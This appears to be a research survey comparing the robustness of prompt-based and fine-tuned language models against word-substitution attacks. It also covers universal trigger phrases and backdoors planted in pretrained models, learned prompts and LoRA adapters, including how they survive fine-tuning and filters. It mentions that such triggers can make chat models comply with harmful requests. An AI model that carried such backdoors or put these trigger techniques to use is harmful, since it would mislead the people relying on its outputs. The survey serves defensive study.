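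The gains were also uneven. On MNLI with familiar genres, iPET reached 60.3% under attack, compared with 51.8% for full fine-tuning. But on RTE, iPET scored 58.1% and PET 54.0%, compared with 73.0% for full fine-tuning. A faulty prompt may have contributed to PET's low score. One of its four RTE templates, as Nookala and colleagues print it, contains the first sentence twice and leaves out the second, so a model trained with it could not do the task.

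Both methods are more demanding than LM-BFF in some respects. PET requires training four models and running all of them on every input. The original version avoids running all four by training a single final classifier, but Nookala and colleagues did not test whether that classifier is as robust as the ensemble. iPET needs unlabelled text from the right domain and several rounds of training. The alternatives also have drawbacks, since labelling more examples defeats the purpose of few-shot learning and larger models are harder to deploy.

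### What a fixed set of attacks can't measure

AdvGLUE is a static dataset, so its attacks did not specifically target the few-shot models or account for their templates or demonstrations. Nookala and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An attacker with access to one of these models could probably lower its accuracy further, and the ranking of methods might change. Raman and colleagues attacked each model directly and found that prompts made models trained on full datasets more robust.

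The drop from GLUE to AdvGLUE also partly reflects differences in difficulty unrelated to the attacks. Nookala and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the standard GLUE evaluation data instead of the unaltered originals of the AdvGLUE examples. Some AdvGLUE examples, such as those from ANLI, have no original and are hard for other reasons. Fully fine-tuned ALBERT scored 67.6% on the typo attacks and 26.9% on the ANLI examples. *Decomposed Trust* avoids this problem by comparing each altered example with its original.

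### Newer models on AdvGLUE

The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that the team behind AdvGLUE made a successor, AdvGLUE++, to test larger models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA. Researchers still use the original. *SafeLM* (2026), which proposes a method for training language models on data that stay with their owners, reports better AdvGLUE scores than its baselines on all five tasks.

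In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 language models on both benchmarks without fine-tuning them. They used 576 of the public AdvGLUE examples. The scores below are for DeepSeek Chat, a large general-purpose model, and iPET. The iPET scores come from Nookala and colleagues and are directly comparable only if they are also based on the public set.

| Task | DeepSeek Chat | iPET with ALBERT |
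|---|---|---|
| RTE | 91.4 | 58.1 |
| QNLI | 79.1 | 57.4 |
| QQP | 75.6 | 59.6 |
| MNLI | 74.4 | 60.3 |
| SST-2 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek Chat was far ahead on four tasks but not on SST-2, which consists of film reviews. Individual crowd workers agreed with the majority label on 92% of the automatically altered examples from RTE and 87% from SST-2. The model was therefore about as accurate as a person on RTE but had much room for improvement on SST-2. Deniz and colleagues also found that GPT-4o did poorly on adversarial examples from MNLI. These results date from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

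The public AdvGLUE examples have been online since 2021, so recent models may have seen them in pretraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether such exposure affects robustness on GLUE tasks and ANLI, using texts with words deleted or shuffled. For two of their eight models, they could count exact matches between the benchmarks and the public pretraining data. They found no link between exposure and robustness, and attribute the models' robustness to shortcuts in the datasets. They did not test AdvGLUE, whose examples were selected because they fooled models, so exposure might matter more there.

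## Full-data fine-tuning through prompts under word-substitution attacks

Raman and colleagues searched for new altered texts to attack each model they tested, whereas AdvGLUE is a fixed set of such texts. They also trained on full datasets, where researchers had rarely used prompts because prompts barely improve ordinary accuracy there.

Their method, MVP (model-tuning via prompts), is prompt-based fine-tuning of all the weights, except that each input goes through several templates. For BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, the templates include "I think ___" and "The answer is ___", and the answer words are "true" and "false". A label can also have several answer words. The score of a label *y* for an input *x* is

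$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max_{a \in A_y} z_t(a \mid x)$$

where *T* is the set of templates, *A*<sub>y</sub> is the set of answer words for the label, and *z*<sub>t</sub>(*a* | *x*) is the raw score of word *a* in the gap of template *t*. In other words, the best-scoring word represents its label in each template, and MVP averages these scores over the templates. The main experiments used four templates and one answer word per label. PET trains a separate model for each template, but MVP uses the same weights for all of them.

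Most experiments used RoBERTa-base, whose usual classifier head has two randomly initialized layers. The first is a 768 × 768 matrix with about 590,000 weights, and the second is a smaller matrix with 768 weights per label.

### Synonyms and misspellings

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs only the model's outputs. It finds the words that matter most to a prediction and replaces them with close synonyms until the label changes. Raman and colleagues also used TextBugger, BERT-Attack and an attack that misspells words. Their version of TextBugger chooses from fewer synonyms, while BERT-Attack takes replacements from BERT's predictions. They ran each attack on 1,000 test examples and generally let it change at most 10% of the words, or 30% on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four topics.

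These limits strongly affect the results. RoBERTa-base with a classifier head kept 40.2% accuracy on SST-2 when TextFooler ran under them. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextFooler at its default settings, without the 10% limit, and the same kind of model kept only 7.8%. Attackers who have the model's weights can do much more damage. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), such an attack cut the accuracy of four BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers from 78–86% to below 1%. Raman and colleagues' scores are useful for comparing models under the same limits, but they don't show how well a model would withstand a determined attacker.

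### Accuracy under attack

The table gives accuracy in percent for RoBERTa-base, averaged over three runs. Adversarial training here means shifting the input's word vectors slightly at each step, in the direction that most increases the loss, and training the model on the shifted vectors.

| Dataset | Attack | Head | Head, adversarial training | MVP | MVP, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
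| SST-2 | None | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| | TextFooler | 40.2 | 44.0 | 46.9 | 53.8 |
| | TextBugger | 65.4 | 68.5 | 69.8 | 71.7 |
| | BERT-Attack | 70.3 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| | Misspellings | 45.2 | 49.3 | 50.5 | 54.9 |
| AG News | None | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| | TextFooler | 42.9 | 47.7 | 51.5 | 62.7 |
| | TextBugger | 61.8 | 65.6 | 68.7 | 75.3 |
| | BERT-Attack | 79.1 | 81.1 | 85.3 | 88.2 |
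| | Misspellings | 76.8 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | None | 80.6 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| | TextFooler | 28.2 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 52.2 |
| | TextBugger | 38.3 | 44.4 | 46.8 | 56.7 |
| | BERT-Attack | 48.1 | 57.6 | 61.5 | 69.4 |
| | Misspellings | 42.9 | 47.4 | 51.6 | 59.7 |

MVP was more accurate than the plain classification head under every attack, by an average of 8.1 points. The two had nearly the same accuracy on unattacked inputs, so MVP does better on robust accuracy, relative drop and effective robustness. Adversarial training added an average of 6.4 points to MVP and 4.9 to the head.

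Even without adversarial training, MVP did better than three earlier defences that make the head harder to fool. FreeLB++ repeats the shift of the word vectors ten times per training step, InfoBERT also penalises the model for keeping noisy information about the input, and AMDA trains on attacked examples and blends of examples. MVP beat the best of these by about 3.4 points on average, but led FreeLB++ by only 0.1 on misspelled SST-2 reviews. Raman and colleagues estimate that MVP takes about twice as much computation as standard training, and that earlier defences take five to ten times as much.

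The results were less clear for GPT-2, which reads from left to right. Under TextFooler on AG News, MVP raised its accuracy from 27.6% to 31.4%, but a head with adversarial training reached 39.6%, so a prompt isn't always a substitute for adversarial training.

The earlier defences may also have been easy to outperform. In Wang and Lin's tests without the word limit, three forms of adversarial training on word vectors gave RoBERTa-base between 6.4% and 9.2% accuracy under attack on SST-2, close to the undefended model's 7.8%. Their own defence, which adjusts the model's confidence during training, reached 48.9%. They did not test prompts, so how MVP would compare is unknown.

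Since adjusting confidence has such a large effect, extreme confidence may also explain MVP's lead. TextFooler uses small changes in the model's probabilities to find which words to replace. If a model gives nearly every prediction a probability close to 1, replacing one word barely changes the output, which gives the search little guidance. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that models with extremely high or low confidence can look robust for this reason. Raman and colleagues do not report checking confidence. Dividing each model's raw scores by a constant before the attack would be one way to check, because it makes probabilities less extreme without changing any predicted label. If MVP kept its lead, extreme confidence would be an unlikely explanation.

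### Tests of three explanations

Raman and colleagues considered three reasons for MVP's robustness. The random head might damage what the model learned in pretraining. Filling a gap might preserve that knowledge because the model was pretrained on the same task, an explanation they call task alignment. The meanings of the answer words might also help. They tested these ideas by changing one part of a model at a time. The table shows ordinary accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler.

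| RoBERTa-base model | BoolQ | BoolQ attacked | AG News | AG News attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer random head | 80.6 | 28.2 | 94.5 | 42.9 |
| One-layer random head | 81.3 | 37.4 | 93.7 | 46.7 |
| No head, answer words scored at the classification symbol | 82.4 | 36.5 | 94.7 | 47.2 |
| One-layer head, fitted first (LP-FT) | 81.6 | 37.5 | 94.5 | 46.5 |
| Random layer followed by a fitted layer | 81.3 | 33.9 | 94.5 | 44.2 |
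| MVP, one template | 81.9 | 35.9 | 94.6 | 48.6 |
| MVP, four templates | 82.0 | 42.9 | 94.3 | 51.5 |
| MVP, four templates, names as answer words | 80.9 | 42.1 | 93.4 | 50.3 |
| Two-layer head, no pretraining | 67.0 | 14.8 | 89.5 | 13.4 |
| MVP, one template, no pretraining | 67.5 | 11.7 | 90.1 | 12.2 |

Removing the randomly initialized 768 × 768 layer raised accuracy under attack by 9.2 points on BoolQ and 3.8 on AG News. Removing the entire head and scoring the answer words at the classification token instead of a mask token gave similar gains. Both results support the random-head explanation.

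LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) trains only the head at first, then the whole model. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proposed it for image models, where it raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 59.3% to 68.9%. The proposed explanation is that a random head makes large errors early in training, and correcting them changes the features (the vectors that the head receives) of inputs similar to the training data. The features of very different inputs change little, so the trained head suits them poorly.

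In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) studied why LP-FT changes the features less. A model's raw scores are *V*φ(*x*) + *b*, where φ(*x*) is the feature vector, *V* the head's weights and *b* a constant. In a small training step, the change in the features is proportional to the size of *V*. This change is multiplied by *V* again to produce the scores, so its effect on them is proportional to the square of that size. If *V* is twice as large, the features need to move only half as far to change the scores by the same amount. Fitting the head first makes *V* larger and leaves smaller errors to correct.

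In the attacks by Raman and colleagues, LP-FT improved on the two-layer head, but its scores of 37.5% and 46.5% are almost identical to those of the randomly initialized one-layer head, so fitting that layer first brought no further benefit. When they put a random 768 × 768 layer in front of the fitted one, accuracy under attack fell by 3.6 points on BoolQ and 2.3 on AG News. The large random layer therefore seems to be the problem, rather than random weights in general. Raman and colleagues write that this last model is over 10 points more robust than the standard head, but in their reported results the gain is 5.7 points on BoolQ and 1.4 on AG News.

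Other evidence on LP-FT is mixed. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) found it no better than other methods for fine-tuning CLIP when the image source changed. Tomihari and Sato also found that the larger head weights can make a model's confidence less accurate, so some of LP-FT's apparent robustness could come from attacks missing word substitutions that would work. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), LP-FT led separate BERT training runs on MNLI to more similar models, which suggests that it steers training away from some solutions.

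When Raman and colleagues initialized all the weights randomly, MVP lost its advantage. They take this as support for the task-alignment explanation. However, the random-head explanation predicts the same result, because a random head can't damage pretrained features that don't exist. The test shows that MVP's advantage depends on pretraining, but it doesn't show how.

Using names such as "jack" and "john" as answer words lowered accuracy under attack by only about a point. Using unused entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary gave 41.2% on BoolQ, compared with 42.9% for the label names, so the meanings of the words explain very little of the gain. With thousands of examples, a model can learn to associate any word with any label, but in few-shot training the choice of words often matters a great deal.

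On BoolQ, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 35.9% with one template to 37.4%, 40.8% and 42.9% with two, three and four. The corresponding figures on AG News were 48.6%, 50.8%, 48.4% and 51.5%. Prediction was about 1.45 times slower with four templates than with one. Combining four templates with four answer words per label raised accuracy to 46.1% on BoolQ and 54.0% on AG News.

The wording of the templates hardly mattered. Used alone on BoolQ, the four templates scored between 35.9% and 38.5%, all well above the two-layer head's 28.2%. They included an empty template with only the gap, which scored 36.1%, and the nonsense template "Ruby emerald ___", which scored 36.8%.

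These results support task alignment less than Raman and colleagues suggest. The four single templates averaged 37.2% on BoolQ, about the same as the one-layer head. Removing the large random layer could therefore account for the whole gain from a single template, and averaging over templates could account for the remaining 5.7 points. On AG News, a single template was 1.4 to 2.1 points ahead of the one-layer heads and the model without a head, but accuracy varied by a similar amount between runs.

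The BERT results are better evidence that something besides the large random layer matters. BERT's classifier head had only one random layer, with 768 weights per label, yet MVP still improved BERT-base by an average of 6.3 points across the same three datasets and four attacks. Template averaging, task alignment or both could be responsible. To separate them, one could give the one-layer head the same four rewordings of each input and average its scores. If it matched MVP, task alignment would explain little of the improvement.

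Results from a different method suggest that the pretraining task can help against these attacks. *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) used masked-word prediction to find and replace suspicious words before classification, which reversed 75–80% of successful TextFooler attacks. What a model learns in pretraining can therefore help expose unnatural substitutions, but this doesn't show that MVP uses that information. Keeping more of a pretrained model could also preserve its weaknesses.

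### Smaller training sets and new data

Raman and colleagues also trained on random fractions of AG News and BoolQ. The smallest AG News sample had 60 examples, about 15 per class, which is close to the usual few-shot setting. MVP learned the task well from this sample, while the model with a head barely learned it. With 5% of the data, about 6,000 examples, MVP was as accurate under attack as the model with a head trained on the full dataset.

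Some of the advantage with little data comes from MVP's higher ordinary accuracy, but MVP also had higher effective robustness on both datasets.

The sentiment transfer test used SST-2, IMDb, Amazon reviews, Rotten Tomatoes and Movie Rationales, another collection of film reviews. On average, MVP did about 2 points better than the head and 1.3 points better than LP-FT, but these averages include tests on the dataset used for training. The table separates those tests from the tests on other datasets.

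| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| LP-FT | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| MVP | 91.6 | 89.2 |

On datasets they had not trained on, MVP was 2.5 points more accurate than the head and 1.7 points more accurate than LP-FT, even though all three were about equally accurate on the dataset they had trained on. MVP beat the head in all 20 transfer tests. These tests don't use an attack program, so MVP's advantage can't be due to a failed search for mistakes. The advantage is modest, however, and all five datasets involve the same task and mostly film reviews.

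### Whether attacked texts keep their labels

Robust accuracy is too low if the attack changes the true label, because correct answers are then counted as wrong. Raman and colleagues showed machine-learning graduate students 83 unaltered BoolQ examples and 167 that had fooled adversarially trained MVP after TextFooler altered them. The students' accuracy was 85% on the unaltered examples and 74% on the altered ones. Their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%, and they judged 29% of the altered texts to be altered, compared with 6% of the unaltered ones.

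The 11-point fall suggests that the attack changed or obscured the answer in about one in eight cases (11/85). If so, correcting for this would raise the model's robust accuracy from 54.0% to about 58%. The estimate is rough because the fall is only about twice its standard error. Raman and colleagues conclude that MVP is more robust than its scores suggest, but the same may be true of the other models. The students saw only texts that had fooled one model, so we can't tell from the study whether the correction would change the models' ranking.

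Larger studies show that validity depends on the attack. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews that nine word-level attacks had altered. People gave the correct label to 88.8% of unaltered texts, 85.9% of TextFooler's and 71.1% of BERT-Attack's. Across all nine attacks, they suspected that a computer had changed the wording in 60.3% of the altered texts. Results from BERT-Attack may therefore need a larger correction than those from TextFooler, though Raman and colleagues limited both attacks more strictly.

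Word substitutions can change a text's meaning without changing its label. In one of TextFooler's altered film reviews, "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether such changes preserved the meaning, and on average they were unsure. When the researchers tightened the attack's rules until people generally agreed that the meaning was the same, its success rate against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the measured vulnerability comes from changes that careful readers would not accept as preserving meaning. The problem may lie in word substitution itself, since *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people who chose the replacements themselves preserved meaning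 no better than programs did.

### Why the two studies disagree about prompts

Nookala and colleagues concluded that plain few-shot prompting makes models less robust than full fine-tuning, while Raman and colleagues concluded that prompts make them more robust. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Nookala and colleagues | Raman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model's training data | 64 examples per class | Full dataset, or fractions of it |
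| Main comparison | Head trained on the full dataset | Head trained on the same data |
| Attack | Fixed AdvGLUE examples | New search against each model |
| Main measure | Relative drop | Robust accuracy |
| Templates | One for LM-BFF, four for PET | Four |
| Demonstrations | Yes for LM-BFF, no for PET | No |
| Main model | ALBERT-xxlarge | RoBERTa-base |

Much of the disagreement comes from the amount of training data. Nookala and colleagues compared a prompt trained on a few examples with a head trained on thousands, so their result combines the effects of the prompt and the smaller dataset. On AG News, MVP needed about 1,500 examples per class to match the fully trained head under attack. A prompted model trained on 64 examples per class could easily be less robust than that head but more robust than a head trained on the same 64 examples per class. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai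 and Shaham (2026) likewise found that accuracy on noisy text falls sharply as the training set shrinks.

The fairer comparison is with the few-shot head, which PET beat by 6.3 points in adversarial accuracy on AdvGLUE. PET is the few-shot method closest to MVP, since it averages over four templates and uses no demonstrations, and its gain is similar to the 8.1 points that Raman and colleagues found. Only LM-BFF, which was level with the few-shot head, does not fit the pattern.

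LM-BFF was no more accurate than the few-shot head under attack, and using relative drop as the measure can't explain this. Using a single template can't explain it on its own either, because MVP with one template beat the two-layer head by 7.7 points on BoolQ and 5.7 on AG News.

Demonstrations are one possible cause. LM-BFF chooses them by their similarity to the input, so changing a few words of the input could also change which demonstrations appear in the prompt. Another possible cause is the type of attack. Extremely confident predictions can make TextFooler's search fail, but they give no protection on AdvGLUE, where the altered texts already exist. If extreme confidence produced much of MVP's lead, a similar model could lose that lead on a fixed test set such as AdvGLUE.

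An experiment on SST-2, which both studies used, could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would fine-tune RoBERTa-base on 64 examples per class with a one-layer head, with one template, and with the same template plus demonstrations. They would test all three models on AdvGLUE and attack each directly with TextFooler, then have people check the altered texts.

If the template beat the head on both tests and adding demonstrations removed its lead, demonstrations would be the likely cause. If the template led only under TextFooler, the difference between fixed and new attacks would matter more, and the researchers should check the models' confidence. If it led on neither test, they could repeat the experiment with more data to see when an advantage appears. Testing a version with four templates at each size would show how much averaging contributes. The researchers should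 also compare the models at equal ordinary accuracy.

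## Trigger phrases inherited from the pretrained model

If a prompt helps fine-tuning preserve what a model learned in pretraining, it may also preserve the model's weaknesses. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this with trigger phrases, short texts that an attacker adds to an input to make a classifier mislabel it. They searched for phrases that disturb word prediction in the public RoBERTa-large model, then added them to the inputs of classifiers fine-tuned from it. Finding the phrases requires a copy of the public model but no access to the classifier or its training data. TextFooler, by contrast, has to query the classifier repeatedly for every text it alters.

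### Why one phrase can fool many classifiers

A prompt-based classifier compares the vector at the mask, **h**, with the stored vector for each answer word. Suppose that adding a phrase shifts **h** by **δ**. The prediction changes from the correct label *y* to another label *y′* if

$$(\mathbf{w}_{v(y')} - \mathbf{w}_{v(y)}) \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta} > (\mathbf{w}_{v(y)} - \mathbf{w}_{v(y')}) \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

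The left side is how far the shift favours the wrong word, and the right side is the correct word's original lead. In the earlier film review example, "terrible" scored 4 and "great" scored 2. A phrase that lowers the score for "terrible" by 1.5 and raises the score for "great" by 1 leaves them at 2.5 and 3, so the label becomes positive.

Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples changes the network only slightly, so a phrase that causes a large shift in the pretrained model tends to cause a similar shift in both a hate speech detector and a fake news detector built from it. The phrase won't make them misclassify every input, because the shift may be too small or may favour the correct label.

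These phrases exist in a model that nobody has tampered with. Xu and colleagues think they come from menu text and code left in the web pages used for pretraining, though their only evidence is what the phrases look like. A backdoor, by contrast, is a weakness that a dishonest supplier plants by training the model to respond to a secret trigger and behave normally otherwise. In the version Xu and colleagues tested, the trigger forces the vector at the mask to a fixed value, regardless of the rest of the text. Anyone who fine-tunes the model then unknowingly ties that value to one of the labels.

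### Success on six tasks

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class on hate speech, IMDb, SST-2 and AG News, and with 64 per class on fake reviews and fake news, which are harder. They used four templates for each task, two with words, such as "It was ___", and two with only a blank before or after the text.

The table gives ordinary accuracy and attack success rates in percent, averaged over the templates. The success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes the model to misclassify. The random and found phrases are five tokens long.

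| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Random words | Found phrases | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9 | 17.7 | 36.0 | 99.7 |
| Fake news | 76.8 | 12.8 | 61.8 | 99.8 |
| Hate speech | 81.8 | 29.2 | 51.1 | 99.6 |
| IMDb | 85.7 | 8.1 | 43.7 | 98.1 |
| SST-2 | 85.5 | 33.0 | 62.6 | 99.9 |
| AG News | 87.1 | 5.6 | 43.9 | 100 |
| Average | 83.8 | 17.7 | 49.9 | 99.5 |

The phrases found by the search succeeded on about half of the texts, leaving a robust accuracy of roughly 42%. However, each attack could try three phrases and counted as a success if any of them worked. If no two phrases worked on the same text, the average phrase would succeed only 17% of the time. The random baseline also had three tries, so the 32-point gap between it and the found phrases is a fair measure of what the search added. Shorter phrases of three tokens succeeded 36.0% of the time, compared with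 12.4% for random words.

Random words did far more damage on SST-2 than on IMDb, probably because five tokens make up a much larger share of a short SST-2 sentence than of an IMDb review.

The planted triggers nearly always worked, although the attacker had six to choose from here. Classifiers built on the tampered model averaged 82.9% accuracy on ordinary inputs, less than a percentage point below those built on the clean model, so testing accuracy on such inputs would not reveal the backdoor.

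### Templates, training data and other models

The success of the found phrases depended heavily on the template. On AG News, they succeeded 43.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 38.3 points across templates. Xu and colleagues also report that five-token phrases, averaged over two sets, succeeded 33% of the time with worded templates and 65% with bare ones. These rates were 7.6% and 60.5% on AG News, and they were close only on fake news (60.9% and 65.4%).

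The overall average of 49.9% therefore overstates the risk for someone who uses a worded template. The words may help because they still show what kind of answer belongs in the gap when the added phrase is confusing. Under TextFooler, however, Raman and colleagues found that an empty template did about as well as a worded one.

The found phrases also generally became less effective as Xu and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 8 to 128 per class. The planted triggers remained almost fully effective throughout.

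The phrases found in RoBERTa-large also worked on classifiers built from BERT-large, with an average success rate of 41%. Xu and colleagues call this strong transfer, but they give no random-word baseline for BERT. Random words achieved 17.7% on RoBERTa, so some of the 41% is probably due to a general sensitivity to irrelevant text.

Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, extended the attack to more natural-sounding phrases and tested them on newer models. On GPT-3.5, which they did not fine-tune, one set of phrases changed 23.8% of correct answers on SST-2 and 64.2% on a fake news task. The fake news figure means little because the model's ordinary accuracy on that task was only 55%, and a small disturbance could easily change such uncertain answers.

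Some trigger phrases make chat models comply with harmful requests. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these phrases transfer inconsistently between models. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that transfer is most reliable from a pretrained model to its own fine-tuned versions, and that it persists after fine-tuning with LoRA.

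### Models with a classifier head

Xu and colleagues concluded that models with a classifier head don't share this vulnerability. A head uses the vector at the classification symbol, not at a mask, so they built new phrases to shift that vector as far as possible in the pretrained model.

The new phrases rarely worked. Five-token phrases had an average success rate of 9.3%, compared with 7.0% for random words. Three-token phrases did slightly worse than random words, at 4.0% against 4.8%. Xu and colleagues observed that the phrases barely changed the vector at the classification symbol, while fine-tuning changed it a lot. No task in RoBERTa's pretraining uses the output at this position, so most of the information the head gets from the vector has to come from fine-tuning.

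This is good evidence that models with a head are harder to attack in this way, but a better search might still find phrases that work. Xu and colleagues also don't report what happens when the phrases built for prompts are added to the inputs of models with a head. Their random-word results suggest that inheritance is not the whole explanation, because the prompted models were more easily disturbed by irrelevant text in general. Random five-token phrases fooled the prompted models 17.7% of the time and the models with a head 7.0%, although their average ordinary accuracy was almost the same (83.8% and 82.9%).

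Using a classification head does not protect against a dishonest model supplier, who can plant a backdoor at the [CLS] token instead of the mask token. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes such an attack.

### Whether this contradicts the case for prompts

These results are compatible with Raman and colleagues' finding that prompts make models more robust, because the two studies used different attacks. Raman and colleagues altered words already in the text, while Xu and colleagues added unrelated text. If prompts keep a model close to its pretraining task, as the task-alignment explanation holds, they could make it more robust to altered words but more vulnerable to trigger phrases inherited from pretraining.

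The amount of training data also differs. Since more data weakens the trigger phrases, a model trained with MVP on a full dataset might resist them fairly well. Adding the phrases to the inputs of both this model and a model with a head trained on the same data would show whether it does.

An added phrase is easier for a person to notice than a synonym, but it usually preserves the original text's meaning. The success rates of Xu and colleagues are therefore less affected by changes in the correct label, which complicate word-substitution results.

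### Filtering out suspicious words

Xu and colleagues' proposed defence removes words that don't fit their surroundings. It measures fit by perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a language model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The filter deletes each word in turn, recalculates the perplexity with GPT-2 large, and permanently removes the word if the text is more predictable without it. The filter is a simpler version of ONION, an earlier method that removes a word only if the drop in perplexity exceeds a threshold.

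On SST-2, the filter cut the success rate of the found phrases from 62.6% to 14.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points. On hate speech, it cut the success rate from 51.1% to 17.9% and lowered accuracy by 5.0 points. Planted triggers still succeeded 79.7% of the time on SST-2 and 87.9% on hate speech.

That last result is surprising, because the planted triggers were single rare tokens, which should be easy to detect. The way successful attacks were counted may explain part of it. Suppose three of the six triggers lead to the wrong label and the filter misses each one independently. The filter would need to miss each trigger only 40–50% of the time for at least one to get through as often as Xu and colleagues found.

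Phrases that read naturally are harder to filter, since deleting one word from a fluent phrase can make the text less predictable. Xu and Wang tested a similar filter on SST-2 with seven-token phrases. It reduced the success rate of the older kind from 87.9% to 39.2%, but left their more natural phrases at about 63%. It also lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on SST-2 and 15.9 on hate speech, too much for most uses.

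A defender could instead train the classifier on attacked examples. *TransferBreaker* (2026) did this for speech recognition, where attacks on a public model also work on private models fine-tuned from it. Training on attacks made against the public model protected the private model much better than training on attacks made against the private model. This might also work for inherited phrases, although audio allows much finer changes than text.

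### Backdoors in learned prompts and LoRA-tuned models

A backdoor can also enter after pretraining. Some methods replace the words of a template with learned prompts, which are vectors adjusted during training. In *BadPrompt*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest company that trains such a classifier for a customer. They started from a clean RoBERTa-large and 16 examples per class, and altered two of the 32 training examples. On three of the five datasets, the trigger then worked more than 97% of the time, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Checking the pretrained model would not reveal this backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that LoRA weights, which users share in large numbers as small files, can carry backdoors too.

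Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor inherited from the pretrained model, but how well this works depends on how much of the model changes. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) found that planted triggers gradually lost their effect as the training set grew if fine-tuning changed all the weights, but persisted if training changed only a learned prompt. The paper cites an earlier result in which the effect dropped sharply only beyond 32,000 training examples, far more than any few-shot user has.

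LoRA also freezes the pretrained weights. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted backdoors in BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The table shows how often, in percent, a rare-word trigger still worked. RoRA is their modified version of LoRA.

| Model | SST-2, full fine-tuning | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, RoRA | CoLA, full fine-tuning | CoLA, LoRA | CoLA, RoRA |
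|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 77.6 | 99.7 | 7.5 | 99.6 | 100 | 4.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13.8 | 99.7 | 6.5 | 99.9 | 100 | 5.7 |
| LLaMA | 33.7 | 100 | 2.3 | 100 | 100 | 30.2 |

LoRA left the backdoor almost untouched. Full fine-tuning did better on SST-2 but failed completely on CoLA, so it isn't a dependable remedy either.

Luong and Chen argue that triggers survive LoRA fine-tuning more because of the size and direction of the weight change than because of its low rank, which is the usual explanation. Low rank means that LoRA's added matrices can change the weights in only a few independent directions. Suppose the frozen weights favour the attacker's label by *b* when the trigger is present, and the LoRA update favours the correct label by *g*. If the update is multiplied by *s*, the correct label leads by *sg* − *b*, so the model chooses it only when *s* > *b*/*g*. In practice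 *g* is small, because LoRA updates are much weaker than the pretrained weights. The tampered models in this experiment could also already do much of the task, so they had little left to learn from fine-tuning.

Increasing *s* weakens the backdoor, but high values also reduce ordinary accuracy. RoRA randomly drops some of the pretrained weights during training so that the update has to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the update and the main directions of the pretrained weights, then scales up the update after training to match their strength. RoRA made training at most 17% slower. It was less effective against a natural-sentence trigger, which still worked 60% of the time on CoLA with BERT and 75% with RoBERTa. The same sentence worked 93.5% of the time against ONION on SST-2 with BERT, compared with 20.7% for the rare word.

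Wei and colleagues' defence searches a suspect model for the fixed output vectors that planted triggers produce, then checks for those vectors when the classifier is in use, so it does not depend on how natural the trigger looks. It correctly identified 92.8% of 960 models as clean or tampered with, and in most cases reduced the triggers' success rate to below 1%. It relies on the frozen model producing nearly the same vectors after training, so it suits learned prompts better than full fine-tuning. It can't be expected to detect the phrases that Xu and colleagues found in the ordinary RoBERTa model, because those phrases have no planted vector to search for.

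## Adversarial training with few trainable parameters and few examples

Backdoors survive LoRA because LoRA leaves the pretrained weights in place. This could also help a model resist altered text, since changing little of the model can limit the damage done by training. Parameter-efficient methods are popular because they save memory and storage, so their effect on robustness matters.

LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix *W*₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that *W* = *W*₀ + *AB*. An attention matrix in BERT-base has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. If *A* has 12 columns and *B* has 12 rows, they have 18,432 weights in total, about 3% as many. An adapter is a small network inserted into each layer, which compresses a vector to perhaps 16 numbers and expands it again. BitFit trains only the biases, the constants that layers add to their outputs. Prefix-tuning places trainable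 vectors before the input at every layer, and the model attends to them as if they were earlier text. For GPT-2 medium, a prefix of ten positions takes up 2 MB, compared with 725 MB for the whole model.

### Whether a mostly frozen model is safer

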